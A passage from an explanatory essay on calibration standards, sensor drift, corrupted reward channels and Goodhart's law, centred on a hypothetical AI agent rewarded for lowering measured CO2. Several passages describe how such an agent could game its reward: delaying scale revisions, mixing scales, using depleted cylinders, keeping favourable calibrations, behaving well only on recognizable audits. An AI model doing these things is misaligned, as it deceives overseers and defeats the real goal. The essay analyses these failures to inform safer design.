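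This arrangement suits a long job because every generation of detectors is calibrated against the same scale, so errors in one generation don't pass to the next. The primaries can drift too, and the laboratory replaced one in 2010 for that reason. Hall and colleagues found no significant drift in the others, but they could not have detected a drift slower than about 0.08 ppm a decade. Over fifty years, drift at that rate would reach 0.4 ppm, equal to eight weeks of rise at the recent rate. Uncorrected detectors that lost half a ppm a year would be 25 ppm out over the same period.

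### An error at the top of the chain

In 2021, NOAA replaced its 2007 CO2 scale, X2007, with X2019 because the old values were slightly too low. Hall and colleagues give two main reasons for the error. The software used the value of a CO2 property for a temperature 10 degrees too high, which made results near 400 ppm about 0.03 ppm too low. Some CO2 also soaked into the rubber seals of the small vessel before staff could take a final reading, a loss of 0.14 ppm in one typical run. The new scale is about 0.18 ppm higher at 400 ppm. Atmospheric CO2 rises by more than that in a month, but the WMO wants stations in the Northern Hemisphere to agree to within 0.1 ppm.

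Years of repeated measurements had not exposed the problem. NOAA's *Current Scale*, an archived description of X2007, gave the primaries an uncertainty of 0.069 ppm and reported no sign of overall drift. Both faults affected every run, so the runs agreed with one another. A discrepancy did appear in a comparison with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses a different method, preparing its CO2 standards by weighing the gases that go into them. When the two laboratories exchanged 30 cylinders in 2010, NOAA's values were 0.19 ppm lower on average. After the revision, the average difference was zero. *Special considerations for updating the primary in situ Mauna Loa record* (Walker and Keeling, 2021) reports that the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which looked after the WMO scale until 1995, also revised its own scale after reassessing its manometer.

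X2019 may also need revision. In some experiments, CO2 escaped into the seals faster at first than the correction assumes, which would leave the new scale about 0.2 ppm too low. X2019 agrees closely with standards made by weighing, which suggests that the remaining error is smaller than that.

Stations then had to convert their past records. NOAA recommends recalculating them from the raw data, or, where that isn't practical, using the formula

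X2019 = 1.00079 × X2007 − 0.142

which turns 400.00 ppm into 400.17 ppm. The formula can't undo particular mistakes. One primary cylinder had a value of 389.64 ppm, but a lookup table listed it as 389.55. The CO2 in one secondary cylinder rose by about 0.2 ppm in two years while its assigned value stayed the same. Recalculating from raw data removes both errors, so a long-lived agent should store its raw readings and calibration history as well as its rewards.

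### Which scale the reward names

Suppose the governments had started the CO2 agent before this revision, and that the air on the day of the change measured 400.00 ppm on the old scale. They could have defined the reward in any of three ways:

| Scale in the reward | Reward on the last day before the revision | Reward on the first day after |
|---|---|---|
| The old scale | −400.00 | −400.00 |
| The new scale, with past rewards recalculated | −400.17 | −400.17 |
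| Whichever scale is current | −400.00 | −400.17 |

A reward on the old scale stays steady and ranks plans almost exactly as before. But a bonus for getting below 400 ppm would arrive when the concentration was still 400.17 ppm on the better scale. The old scale, X2007, also becomes harder to use. NOAA planned to retire it after 2022, so the agent would have to convert new values back to it with a formula that is valid only between 250 and 520 ppm. After several revisions, the agent would need a series of such formulas.

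The governments could not have named the new scale before it existed. Someone would have to amend the reward in the year of the revision, recalculate the earlier rewards, and do both again after the next revision.

A reward defined on whichever scale is current needs no amendment when the scale is revised, but the revision lowers the reward by 0.17 overnight even though the air hasn't changed. Because the laboratory's decisions would directly affect its reward, an agent that foresaw the drop would have a reason to delay the revision and to encourage any revision that lowered the readings.

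The agent could also benefit from mixing scales, since every station it left on the old scale would report a lower value for the same air. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives monthly averages for the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii of 427.87 ppm in July 2025 and 429.12 ppm in July 2026, a rise of 1.25 ppm. If the observatory had gone back to the old scale between those months, the apparent rise would have been 1.05 ppm. NOAA asks laboratories never to mix the two scales in one record.

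A reward that mentions only "ppm" leaves the choice of scale to the agent. It is probably safest to name a dated scale and have the laboratory, not the agent, issue every later conversion. JCGM's entry likewise requires anyone who specifies a reference to state when it was used.

### A metal cylinder in a safe

NOAA can check its gas cylinders against more basic quantities, the pressure and temperature of a gas. For most of its history, the kilogram had no such check. Until 2019, it was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept in a safe in France. As NIST's *Kilogram* explains, the prototype's mass was always exactly one kilogram, even if it lost metal or gathered dirt. Over a century, its official copies gained an average of about 50 micrograms relative to it, but the comparison couldn't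 show whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter.

When the kilogram was defined as the mass of a physical prototype, an agent rewarded for each kilogram of CO2 it captured could have tampered with its reward by cutting the prototype in half. The CO2 it had already captured would then have counted as twice as many kilograms, and by definition the new figure would have been correct. Bridgman's critics raised the same difficulty about defining a concept by its measurement.

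The safe protected the prototype but also kept it out of use. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that from 1992 to 2014, BIPM relied on a set of working standards, which it compared with one another. When the staff brought out the prototype, they found that every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 µg. They had noticed the differences between the standards but not the loss they all shared, and their version of the kilogram was off by 35 µg.

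The standards that BIPM had used most had lost the most mass. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) attributes the losses to wear. BIPM now uses three of its standards once every five years, three once a year, and six for routine work, so wear from handling shows up as a difference between these groups. The CO2 agent's designers could copy this by leaving some gas cylinders sealed for years at a time. That would reveal changes due to use, but not changes that happen to all the cylinders in storage.

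### A constant of nature

Since May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg·m²/s. Any laboratory with the right equipment can now measure a mass without access to the prototype. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) describes the two main methods. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that depends on the constant. The other method adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

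The constant can't wear out, and no agent can alter it, but the apparatus used to measure an object's mass against it can be wrong. In the latest comparison, which ended in 2025, ten institutes' values for the same nominal one-kilogram mass ranged from 51 µg below BIPM's to 9.5 µg above it, according to *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026). The institutes therefore use an agreed value until their results are more consistent. Since March 2026, this has meant subtracting 12 µg from masses based on the old prototype, with an uncertainty of 20 µg.

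This agreed value still depends on metal standards. Stock and Davidson express it as an offset from BIPM's working standards, because they need something stable to link one comparison to the next. The average of the last three comparisons would have put the offset at 14.9 µg, nearly 8 µg more than before, but the rules limit each change to 5 µg to keep the scale steady. A similar limit would reduce the overnight drop in a reward that uses the current CO2 scale. With such a limit, though, everyone knowingly uses a value that differs from the best estimate.

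An agent far from any laboratory could in principle build its own Kibble balance or manometer and never need a reference standard delivered. Its reward would then depend on equipment that it had built and could adjust, with no outside results to check the equipment against.

### The Moon

Satellites cannot easily come back for calibration, and the lamps and reflecting panels they carry for this also age in space. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has developed a way to calibrate satellite sensors with moonlight. After billions of years of sunlight and tiny impacts, the Moon's surface barely changes in how it reflects light. Stone, in *Radiometric Calibration Stability and Inter-calibration of Solar-band Instruments in Orbit*, puts its stability at one part in 100 million a year. No instrument is stable enough to measure such a small change directly, so researchers infer the figure from the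 rate of cratering and the weathering of lunar soil.

SeaWiFS, an Earth-viewing satellite sensor, observed the Moon at least once a month from November 1997. By June 2008, its response had fallen by about 19% in one wavelength band and about 8% in another. Its calibration team fitted curves to these losses and corrected for them, which kept the readings stable to within 0.1% over more than ten years.

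The Moon's surface may be steady, but its apparent brightness changes with its phase and the satellite's viewing angle, so the comparison requires a model that predicts the brightness for each view. USGS built one from more than six years of telescope observations. It predicts changes in brightness to about 1%, but the absolute level is uncertain by 5–10%. The Moon is therefore much more useful for measuring how much a sensor has changed since launch than for checking whether it was accurate to begin with.

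An agent can't change the Moon's surface, but it could adjust the brightness model or leave out inconvenient observations. Many satellites also have to turn away from the Earth to see the Moon, so an agent in charge of the satellite could choose not to turn. At present, satellite operators send their observations to USGS, which compares them with its model. The CO2 agent would still need a cylinder of air with a known CO2 concentration, although moonlight might help to calibrate a satellite that infers CO2 from reflected sunlight.

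### Fifty years of comparisons

The gas cylinders will not last for the whole job. At the end of 2015, the emptiest of the 15 older primaries held about a third of its original gas, and most of the 15 had been in service since 1993. The CO2 concentration in a cylinder can rise once the pressure falls below about 15% of its starting value. A cylinder that used two thirds of its gas in 22 years would, at the same rate, reach that point about six years later.

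The scale can outlast the present cylinders because the laboratory can fill new ones and measure them with the manometer. The scale can also survive damage to the manometer itself. In 2014, the staff broke its small vessel during maintenance, and the replacement changed the ratio of the volumes by 2%. They measured the new ratio, and the next set of results agreed with the previous set to within 0.03 ppm on average. This work depended on skilled people who had no stake in the results.

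It is hard to guarantee that such people will be there for fifty years. In April, *Half of staff at Boulder’s NOAA Global Monitoring Lab face furloughs* (KUNC, 2026) reported that about half the laboratory's staff would go on unpaid leave in May unless the federal government released funds. Three months earlier, *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* (Freedman, 2026) reported that Congress was about to reject a proposal to abolish the NOAA office responsible for greenhouse gas monitoring. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a later proposal to cut funding for Mauna Loa, where NOAA and Scripps take separate measurements that help catch sensor drift. Changes of management can also damage the chain. NOAA took over the WMO scale from Scripps in 1995, and Hall and colleagues found the records of the scales before 2007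 too poor to establish exactly how those scales relate to X2019.

Even if the laboratory survives, it controls only the upper part of the chain. NIST's policy makes other organizations responsible for showing that their own results are traceable. In an unattended network, that job falls to the CO2 agent, which decides when to replace a cylinder and when to recalibrate a detector. Suppose a cylinder's certificate gives 391.87 ppm, but its contents have risen to 392.07 ppm. A detector calibrated with it will read 0.2 ppm too low. An agent that keeps using nearly empty cylinders could therefore earn extra reward without falsifying any numbers. It could also calibrate a detector several times and keep the calibration that gave the lowest readings.

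The standard therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, and someone else has to carry out or check the comparison. The laboratory could send the agent cylinders without revealing their concentrations, then compare the agent's measurements with its own. If the agent could recognize these tests, it might calibrate carefully only for them. Some audits of AI agents are hidden for the same reason. Inspectors could bring their own cylinders every few years, but the agent would then no longer be working alone. Where visits are impractical, as with the Argo floats that measure the oceans for years at a time, researchers have to use other data to judge whether a sensor has drifted.

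### What a standard leaves open

A perfect standard would remove the bias *b* from the drift equation, but someone would still have to choose the quantity *x*. The Planck constant fixes the size of a kilogram, but it doesn't determine whether to weigh captured CO2, emitted CO2 or something else. For its own scale, the WMO chose the fraction of CO2 molecules in dry air, because that fraction stays the same when air expands or takes up water vapour.

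The CO2 agent's dust would also require a choice between measuring free CO2 and total CO2. The same cylinders could calibrate one instrument for each, and both instruments could be accurate to 0.1 ppm while disagreeing by 30 ppm.

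## Whether an agent can tell a drifting sensor from a changing world

If nobody can bring the CO2 agent a fresh reference standard, it has to look for drift in its own data. Some people would let such an agent maintain itself, and they expect a capable one to notice when a detector goes wrong. Others insist on an outside reference, arguing that some drift leaves no trace in the data, so no agent could find it, however intelligent. Who is right depends mostly on whether the detectors' errors have a common cause.

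### One detector

Suppose a single detector's reading falls by 0.2 ppm a year. Leaving noise aside, the change in the reading is the change in true CO2 plus the change in the detector's bias, and many combinations give the same total:

| Change in true CO2 (ppm a year) | Change in bias (ppm a year) | Change in reading (ppm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
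| +2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 |

If the sensor's bias is steady, the agent is succeeding. If the bias is falling by 2.8 ppm a year, CO2 is rising as fast as it did over the past decade. Fifty years of readings would give a more precise estimate of the sum of CO2 and bias, but would not separate the two. Statisticians call this an identification problem because different explanations predict exactly the same data.

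Experiments help only a little. The agent could switch off the capture plants near the detector for a month and watch the reading rise, which would show that the plants work and that the detector still responds to CO2. But the readings before and after the switch contain nearly the same bias, which cancels in the comparison, so the agent learns nothing about how large the bias is.

Knowing how detectors age is more useful. Suppose laboratory tests of the same model found that its bias falls by 0.5 ppm a year, give or take 0.1. A reading that falls by 0.2 ppm a year then implies that true CO2 is rising by about 0.3 ppm a year. The uncertainty of 0.1 ppm a year grows to 2 ppm after twenty years, and further readings from the same detector won't reduce it. The estimate assumes that the detector ages on its mast as others did in the laboratory.

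*Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) develops this idea for networks of sensors. It separates environmental drift, in which something other than the measured quantity, such as temperature, affects the output, from sensor drift, in which the sensor itself changes. An agent can often correct environmental drift by measuring the other influence. For sensor drift, the paper models how each sensor's response changes over time and schedules a calibration when the predictions become too uncertain. Choosing the calibration dates this way reduced the network's mean squared error by a further 11.4%, but the method still needs calibrations.

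Most calibration methods assume that sensors don't drift. *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) notes that the conventional approach places a reference instrument beside every cheap sensor and treats the relationship between the two as stable. The paper tests long-term drift separately, by training a model on data from an initial period and then having it correct readings from sensors that have since changed.

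### More detectors

A second detector in the same air lets the agent compare readings. True CO2 affects both equally, so it cancels from the difference:

reading A − reading B = bias A − bias B + noise

If detector A's reading falls by 0.2 ppm a year while detector B's stays level, at least one of them is drifting. A's bias may be falling while CO2 stays the same, or B's may be rising while CO2 falls. If the reading from a third detector, C, also stays level, A is probably the one drifting, because otherwise B and C would both have to be drifting upward at the same rate. That is unlikely if the detectors age independently, but unsurprising if B and C came from the same factory and A didn't.

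When all the detectors drift together, every difference stays at zero and the comparison reveals nothing. If each detector's drift has a shared part and an independent individual part, the typical drift of an average of *N* detectors is

√(shared² + individual²/*N*)

If the shared part of the drift is 0.2 ppm a year and the individual part is 0.3, one detector typically drifts by 0.36 ppm a year and the average of 400 detectors by 0.20. The agent could measure the individual part very accurately from the spread between detectors, but it would see no sign of the shared part, which accounts for nearly all the error in the average.

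*On the choice of reference in offset calibration* (Rajan, 2022) gives the general result that sensors measuring the same thing need at least one reference before anyone can work out their offsets, the constant parts of their biases. Without an outside standard, an engineer can treat one sensor as correct, which gives all the others its error, or assume that the offsets average to zero, which gives the whole network the average error. Assuming a zero average is usually better because it avoids relying on a single sensor and, if all the sensors are equally noisy, halves the variance that noise causes in the estimated offsets. But it removes the bias only if the true offsets average to zero.

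An experiment with real CO2 detectors shows how much this choice can matter. Rajan, van Schaijk and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks*, put five infrared detectors side by side in an office for a working week. A laboratory had calibrated one of them, and another was badly wrong. The researchers calibrated the group in four ways and compared the results with the readings of the good detector:

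| Method | Average error (ppm) |
|---|---|
| Match the good detector | 20–24 for the other four |
| Match the bad detector | 527 |
| "Blind" calibration, with no reference | 544 |
| Match the group average | 42–46 |

The group average worked well because, as Rajan and colleagues note, most of the detectors were working properly. When the detectors were matched to the bad one, all five had the same average error to two decimal places, and that error was larger than the CO2 concentration of outdoor air. Agreement between sensors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when one sensor has been used to calibrate the rest.

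At night the empty office filled with outdoor air, which contained about 410 ppm of CO2, so a detector there could use that air as a reference and reset itself to 410 every night. The CO2 agent can't do the same, because its task is to change outdoor CO2. Whether it lowered the true concentration to 400 ppm or let it rise to 450, a nightly reset would return the reading to 410 and hide whether the agent had succeeded.

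### Corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, study a more general version of this problem. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't see this reward. It sees

observed reward in *s* = C_s(true reward in *s*)

where the corruption function C_s describes what the reward channel does in that state. If C_s leaves every number unchanged, the agent sees the truth. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1.

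The paper measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything from the start. Because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, its regret in the worst world it might face is what matters.

Without some limit on the possible corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. By the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, if the set of possible worlds includes every true reward function and every corruption function, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

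The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a state with true reward 0.9 has true reward 0.1 instead, and the corruption function also changes so that the agent sees the same numbers as before. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over *t* steps in the original world, it collects *t* − G in the mirror world. Let M be the highest total that any agent could collect in the original world and *m* the lowest. The mirror world's highest total is then *t* − *m*, and the two regrets are

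M − G in the original world
(*t* − *m*) − (*t* − G) = G − *m* in the mirror world

These add up to M − *m*, whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least half of M − *m*. In the world where M − *m* is largest, M − *m* is also the regret of the worst possible agent, which proves the theorem.

For the house robot, the shower's high reward might therefore be false, but so might the reward for baking cakes. The table of explanations for a falling CO2 reading has the same structure, because an opposite change in the error can mask any change in the true value.

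Everitt and colleagues therefore add the assumptions that the designers have made sure some states are safe, meaning free of corruption, and that at most *q* of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. Even then, an ordinary agent can end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step when only two of 100 risky states are corrupt.

An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one, much as inverse reward design does, can do just as badly. It aims for true reward but can't find out which observed rewards are false, because it learns about each state's reward only while in that state and so never gets evidence against a false one. It settles in whichever state looks best, even though that state's reward may be corrupt.

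### Cross-checking

The agent can do much better if it receives information about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe that state's reward from a safe state.
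- The agent can observe it from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number that could be corrupt.

If at most two observers can be wrong, five are enough, because at least three will report the true reward and the agent can take a majority vote. The paper suggests that these reports could come from stories, which can describe almost any situation, or from a supervisor, who can evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the laboratory. The agent could also watch a person act, but this is less helpful because it mainly reveals the value of situations within that person's immediate reach.

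The two conditions match the two sides of the argument about self-maintenance. A majority vote needs no outside authority, but it needs a limit on how many observers can fail. A safe state is an outside reference. For the CO2 agent, it might be a laboratory that measures flasks of air against the international CO2 scale.

The majority vote handles sensor drift poorly. Five detectors with ageing lamps may all be wrong after twenty years, and a vote would then confirm their shared error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The vote also requires all correct reports to match exactly, but ageing makes nearly every detector slightly wrong.

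"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" discusses assuming that the observed reward always stays within a small distance of the true one, but none of the paper's examples would satisfy this. A short circuit, for example, can produce a false reward that is as wrong as the scale allows. The assumption would suit slow drift better, at least for a while. A detector that loses half a ppm a year stays within 5 ppm of the truth for ten years.

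The model also assumes that corruption never changes, so the same state always gives the same false reward. The paper leaves changing corruption as an open question. Making the date part of the state would allow for drift, since "clean air in year one" and "clean air in year twenty" could then be corrupted differently, but the proof would no longer apply because it requires that the agent can return to any state, including those in year one.

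Later work on unreliable rewards often assumes errors that resemble drift even less. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), each step has a small, independent chance of an arbitrary false reward. An agent can discount these rare errors by comparing many rewards for the same action, but drift affects every step.

### Choosing at random among good options

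When an agent can't cross-check, it can limit the damage by quantilizing instead of maximizing observed reward. A quantilizing agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and picks one at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, and true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.968, about 32 states qualify. The agent has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one, and otherwise gets at least 0.968. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.94, compared with almost nothing for an agent that always goes to a corrupt state with the highest observed reward. In general, with the best threshold, the average loss per step is at most

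1 − (1 − √(share of corrupt states))²

This gives 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are. The result assumes that good states are plentiful, that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that it can stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues admit that an agent can't usually stay in one state and keep collecting high reward. They give a version without that assumption, but its guarantee is often much weaker.

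They tested the method in a simple grid world with 25 squares. One square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while one or more good squares had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each:

| Agent | Good squares | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizing agent, threshold 0.8 | 1 | 0.979 | 0.049 |
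| Standard learner | 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizing agent, threshold 0.8 | 4 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The observed rewards barely indicate which agent did well. Randomizing helped greatly when good squares outnumbered the corrupt one, though results varied widely between runs because the agent sometimes picked the corrupt square. With a single good square, lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the true reward to 0.378, still less than half of the available reward.

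Randomizing could help the CO2 agent choose sites for capture plants. If only a few of the many good sites are upwind of a detector, a random choice would keep the agent from building all its plants at those few. Randomizing wouldn't help with drift that all the detectors share, because that drift affects every site and plan.

### Argo

Oceanographers have dealt with unattended sensors for more than twenty years. Argo is an international network of floats that drift through the oceans and measure temperature and salinity at different depths. By 2023 it had collected over two million sets of measurements, known as profiles. Ships occasionally recover a float, but most floats never return for recalibration.

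Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023), in *Argo salinity*, describe how the Argo programme corrects salinity readings from drifting sensors. For each float, software estimates what the salinity should be along its path, using nearby measurements of known quality. It compares the float's readings with these estimates at temperatures where salinity varies least, usually in deep water. It then fits a smooth correction to the differences over many profiles, so that a passing eddy doesn't look like a sensor fault.

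The reference measurements come from two databases, one with measurements from ships and the other with data from Argo floats that seemed not to need correction. An unnoticed error in those floats could therefore affect the correction of others. The programme updates both databases about once a year because the oceans themselves are changing.

The software alone can't determine whether a trend is drift. A float may report saltier water because its sensor has drifted, it has moved into a different body of water, or the ocean there has become saltier. Trained operators inspect the data and use their knowledge of the region to decide. They need a long enough record to judge, so corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurements.

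As of April 2022, about 10% of all profiles had drifted salty and about 4% had drifted fresh, by amounts operators could correct. Another 12% could not be corrected because of severe drift or other malfunctions. About 54% needed no correction, and 20% were still waiting for a decision. Contamination at the surface caused most of the fresh drift. Early floats spent 6 to 18 hours at the surface sending data to satellites. Fresh drift became less common after a newer satellite system cut that time to about half an hour.

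The salty drift was harder to deal with because many sensors shared it. From 2015, a protective material in one manufacturer's sensors began to deteriorate prematurely. A notice to data users from Argo (2021) links the problem to particular production batches, and in some of them more than half the sensors had drifted salty by the end of their second year. The drift affected about 17% of profiles at its peak in 2017 and 2018.

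Several widely used datasets then wrongly showed the whole ocean becoming saltier after 2015. Zhou (2024), summarizing a study of these datasets, reports that the false rise was equivalent to a fall in sea level of about 1 mm a year. Disagreement between the datasets tripled between 2015 and 2019. One dataset with stricter quality control showed no such rise. Estimates of the ocean's mass and of sea level that relied on Argo's salinity data also stopped agreeing with independent, direct satellite measurements.

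Evidence from Argo supports some claims on both sides. Correction without recovering the sensor works well for many floats. When Wong and colleagues compared corrected profiles with nearby ship measurements, the average difference was only 0.0003 salinity units, although individual differences were typically about 0.017. But only about 20% of the corrected profiles had a suitable ship measurement nearby, and many of those measurements had already been used to make the corrections. Small, constant offsets are also harder to spot than strong drift, and Wong and colleagues suspect that many remain. A capable AI agent might learn the operators' judgement, but it would still lack the nearby measurements needed to find these offsets.

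The CO2 agent would have a harder task than Argo's operators. Salinity in much of the deep ocean barely changes over decades, so old measurements there remain a good reference. The atmosphere has no comparably steady layer, because CO2 spreads through all of it. If the agent adjusted its detectors to match measurements from fifteen years earlier, and CO2 had risen by 2.6 ppm a year since, it would remove 39 ppm of real increase as though it were drift. It might make this mistake even without a motive to bias the calibration.

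### Nine years of irrigation

A simulated irrigation system seems to give much stronger support for self-maintenance. In *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to water plants in Arequipa, Peru. Every hour, an agent could give a short pulse of water, a long one or none. Its reward was highest when soil moisture was 0.6 and fell as the soil became wetter or drier. Watering also reduced the reward slightly. The moisture sensor's readings drifted upward by 0.001 a day, so the soil seemed wetter than it was.

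One agent saw only the sensor. The other also saw the output of a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the real system and estimates its state. After training, the researchers stopped both agents from learning and tested them on nine years of hourly weather data:

| | Sensor only | Sensor and digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 57,556 | 415,662 |
| Typical distance from the target moisture | 0.476 | 0.224 |
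| Water used (units) | 156 | 716 |

The agent with only the sensor gradually stopped watering because the soil appeared wet enough. The other agent kept watering and earned 7.2 times as much reward. The paper reports this as "722% higher", but 7.2 times as much is 622% higher.

Monroy and colleagues describe the successful agent as self-calibrating. It had an unusual advantage because its digital twin was the simulation itself and always gave the true soil moisture. They report that the agent learned to treat the sensor as unreliable and ignore it. This shows that a learning agent can find out which of two signals to trust, which is useful, but the agent didn't correct the sensor. Monroy and colleagues chose a perfect twin to isolate this ability and leave imperfect ones to future work.

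Some details of the experiment are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes the drift during training as near zero, but gives the same rate as in the test, 0.001 a day. Over the year of training data, that would add up to 0.37, more than half the target moisture. The paper also says that both agents did well for the first 500 days because noise masked the drift, but by day 500 the drift was 0.5, or 25 times the typical noise.

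The experiment's most important assumption is that the reward came from the true soil moisture, not from the sensor. During training, an agent that relied on a misleading reading received less reward, so it learned to rely on the twin instead. The CO2 agent can't learn this from its reward, because that reward comes from the same detectors that drift.

It is easy to work out what would happen if the irrigation reward also came from the sensor. Ignoring noise, the reading on day *t* is the true moisture plus 0.001 × *t*. The reward is highest when the reading is 0.6, so the most rewarding true moisture is 0.6 − 0.001 × *t*:

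| Day | Sensor error | True moisture that earns full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 0 |

After 600 days, completely dry soil would earn full reward, and the agent would also save the cost of watering. An agent that followed the reward closely could keep its score near the maximum until then while the plants died. Its reward would have to fall only after day 600, because the sensor would then read above 0.6 even with no water left in the soil to remove.

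Adding the perfect digital twin to the agent's observations wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would learn to use the twin to dry the soil at the right rate.

The designers could compute the reward from the twin instead. This would solve the problem if the twin were perfect, but real twins depend on weather data and assumptions about the soil, both of which can become less accurate. If the twin's estimate also drifted upward, at half the sensor's rate, completely dry soil would earn full reward after 1,200 days. The agent would see the gap between the sensor's reading and the twin's estimate grow by 0.0005 a day, but with nothing else to compare them with, it couldn't tell how much of the gap came from each.

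## How long a proxy goes on tracking its target

Even a sensor that never drifts can become a poor basis for a reward if the world around it changes. The simplest model of a proxy is

target = slope × proxy + remainder

The slope is how much the target changes with each one-unit change in the proxy, and the remainder is everything else that affects the target. In proxy decay, the slope or the remainder shifts over time while the sensor keeps measuring the proxy correctly, so recalibrating the sensor doesn't help.

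For the CO2 agent, the target is the average concentration in the whole atmosphere and the proxy is the average at the surface stations. Suppose the slope is 1 and the remainder starts at zero. If capture plants beside the stations lower the proxy by 2.6 ppm while the average for the whole atmosphere barely changes, the remainder rises to almost 2.6 ppm.

Some decay would happen whatever the agent did. For example, a lasting change in the winds could bring cleaner air to the stations. As with sensor drift, a shift in the remainder that is the same under every plan doesn't change which plan ranks first. Neither does such a shift in the slope, as long as the slope stays positive. Decay that the agent causes is more harmful because it differs between plans. An agent that maximizes the proxy will favour plans that improve the proxy easily, including those that don't improve the target.

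### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
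|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest proxy values also selects for the proxy's errors | A coach who picks players by height alone gets a team that is less good than it is tall |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Height above the ground predicts wind speed, but the relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere |
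| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | Wind speed shows where to build windmills, but many windmills in one place slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | The British in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

Regressional error grows with optimization pressure, which is how hard someone selects for high proxy values. Suppose an agent rates possible sites for capture plants, and the sites' quality and the agent's errors follow bell curves of the same width. A site rated 4 points above average is then, on average, really 2 points above it, and a site rated 8 points above is really 4. The gap between rating and quality doubles, but the top-rated site is still the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this result depends on the bell curve. If very large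 errors are more common than equally large differences in quality, a higher rating can go with lower quality among the top-rated sites. Time alone doesn't make this worse unless the errors grow.

Extremal failure also grows with optimization pressure, but it can grow with time alone, because the world can reach extreme conditions without anyone optimizing. Causal failure occurs only when someone acts, and it builds up for as long as they keep acting. Adversarial failure grows with the size of the reward and with time, since people need a while to discover that breeding cobras is profitable. To the governments, the CO2 agent is like the cobra breeders, because they reward it for a proxy and let it choose the method.

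### Night lights

Scientists track light pollution mainly with a satellite sensor that photographs the whole Earth at night. It measures how much light leaves the ground, a proxy for how bright the night sky looks to people. *Citizen scientists report global rapid reductions in the visibility of stars* (Kyba, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2023) cites satellite measurements in which light emissions grew by 2.2% a year worldwide from 2012 to 2016.

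Kyba and colleagues estimated how fast the night sky is brightening from observations by volunteers in a project called Globe at Night, who compare the sky above them with eight star maps and choose the closest match. The researchers analysed 51,351 of these observations from 2011 to 2022, leaving out those with clouds, moonlight or twilight. Because different places took part in different years, they compared each observation with a 2014 map of sky brightness. The loss of visible stars matched a sky brightening by 9.6% a year. At that rate, a child born where 250 stars were visible would see about 100 there at eighteen.

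The gap was wider when the researchers looked at the satellite record for the volunteers' own locations from 2014 to 2021:

| Region | Sky brightness from star counts (% a year) | Satellite signal at the same places (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| World | +9.6 | −0.23 |
| North America | +10.4 | −0.80 |
| Europe | +6.5 | −0.32 |

Over these years, cities were replacing orange sodium street lamps with white LEDs. The satellite sensor doesn't detect wavelengths below 500 nanometres, but white LEDs usually emit strongly between 400 and 500. This blue light also scatters more in the air, and human eyes become more sensitive to it at night. The switch to LEDs can therefore lower the satellite signal while brightening the sky. The volunteers live mostly in Europe and North America, so their figure isn't a true world average, and direct glare from new lamps may account for some of the decline in visible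 stars. Neither problem seems likely to explain why the two trends go in opposite directions at the same places.

Bará and Castro-Torres (2024), in *Diverging evolution of light pollution indicators*, calculated the effects of replacing all of a city's sodium lamps with LEDs that emit the same amount of light, as perceived by human daytime vision. LEDs with a higher colour temperature, measured in kelvin (K), are bluer.

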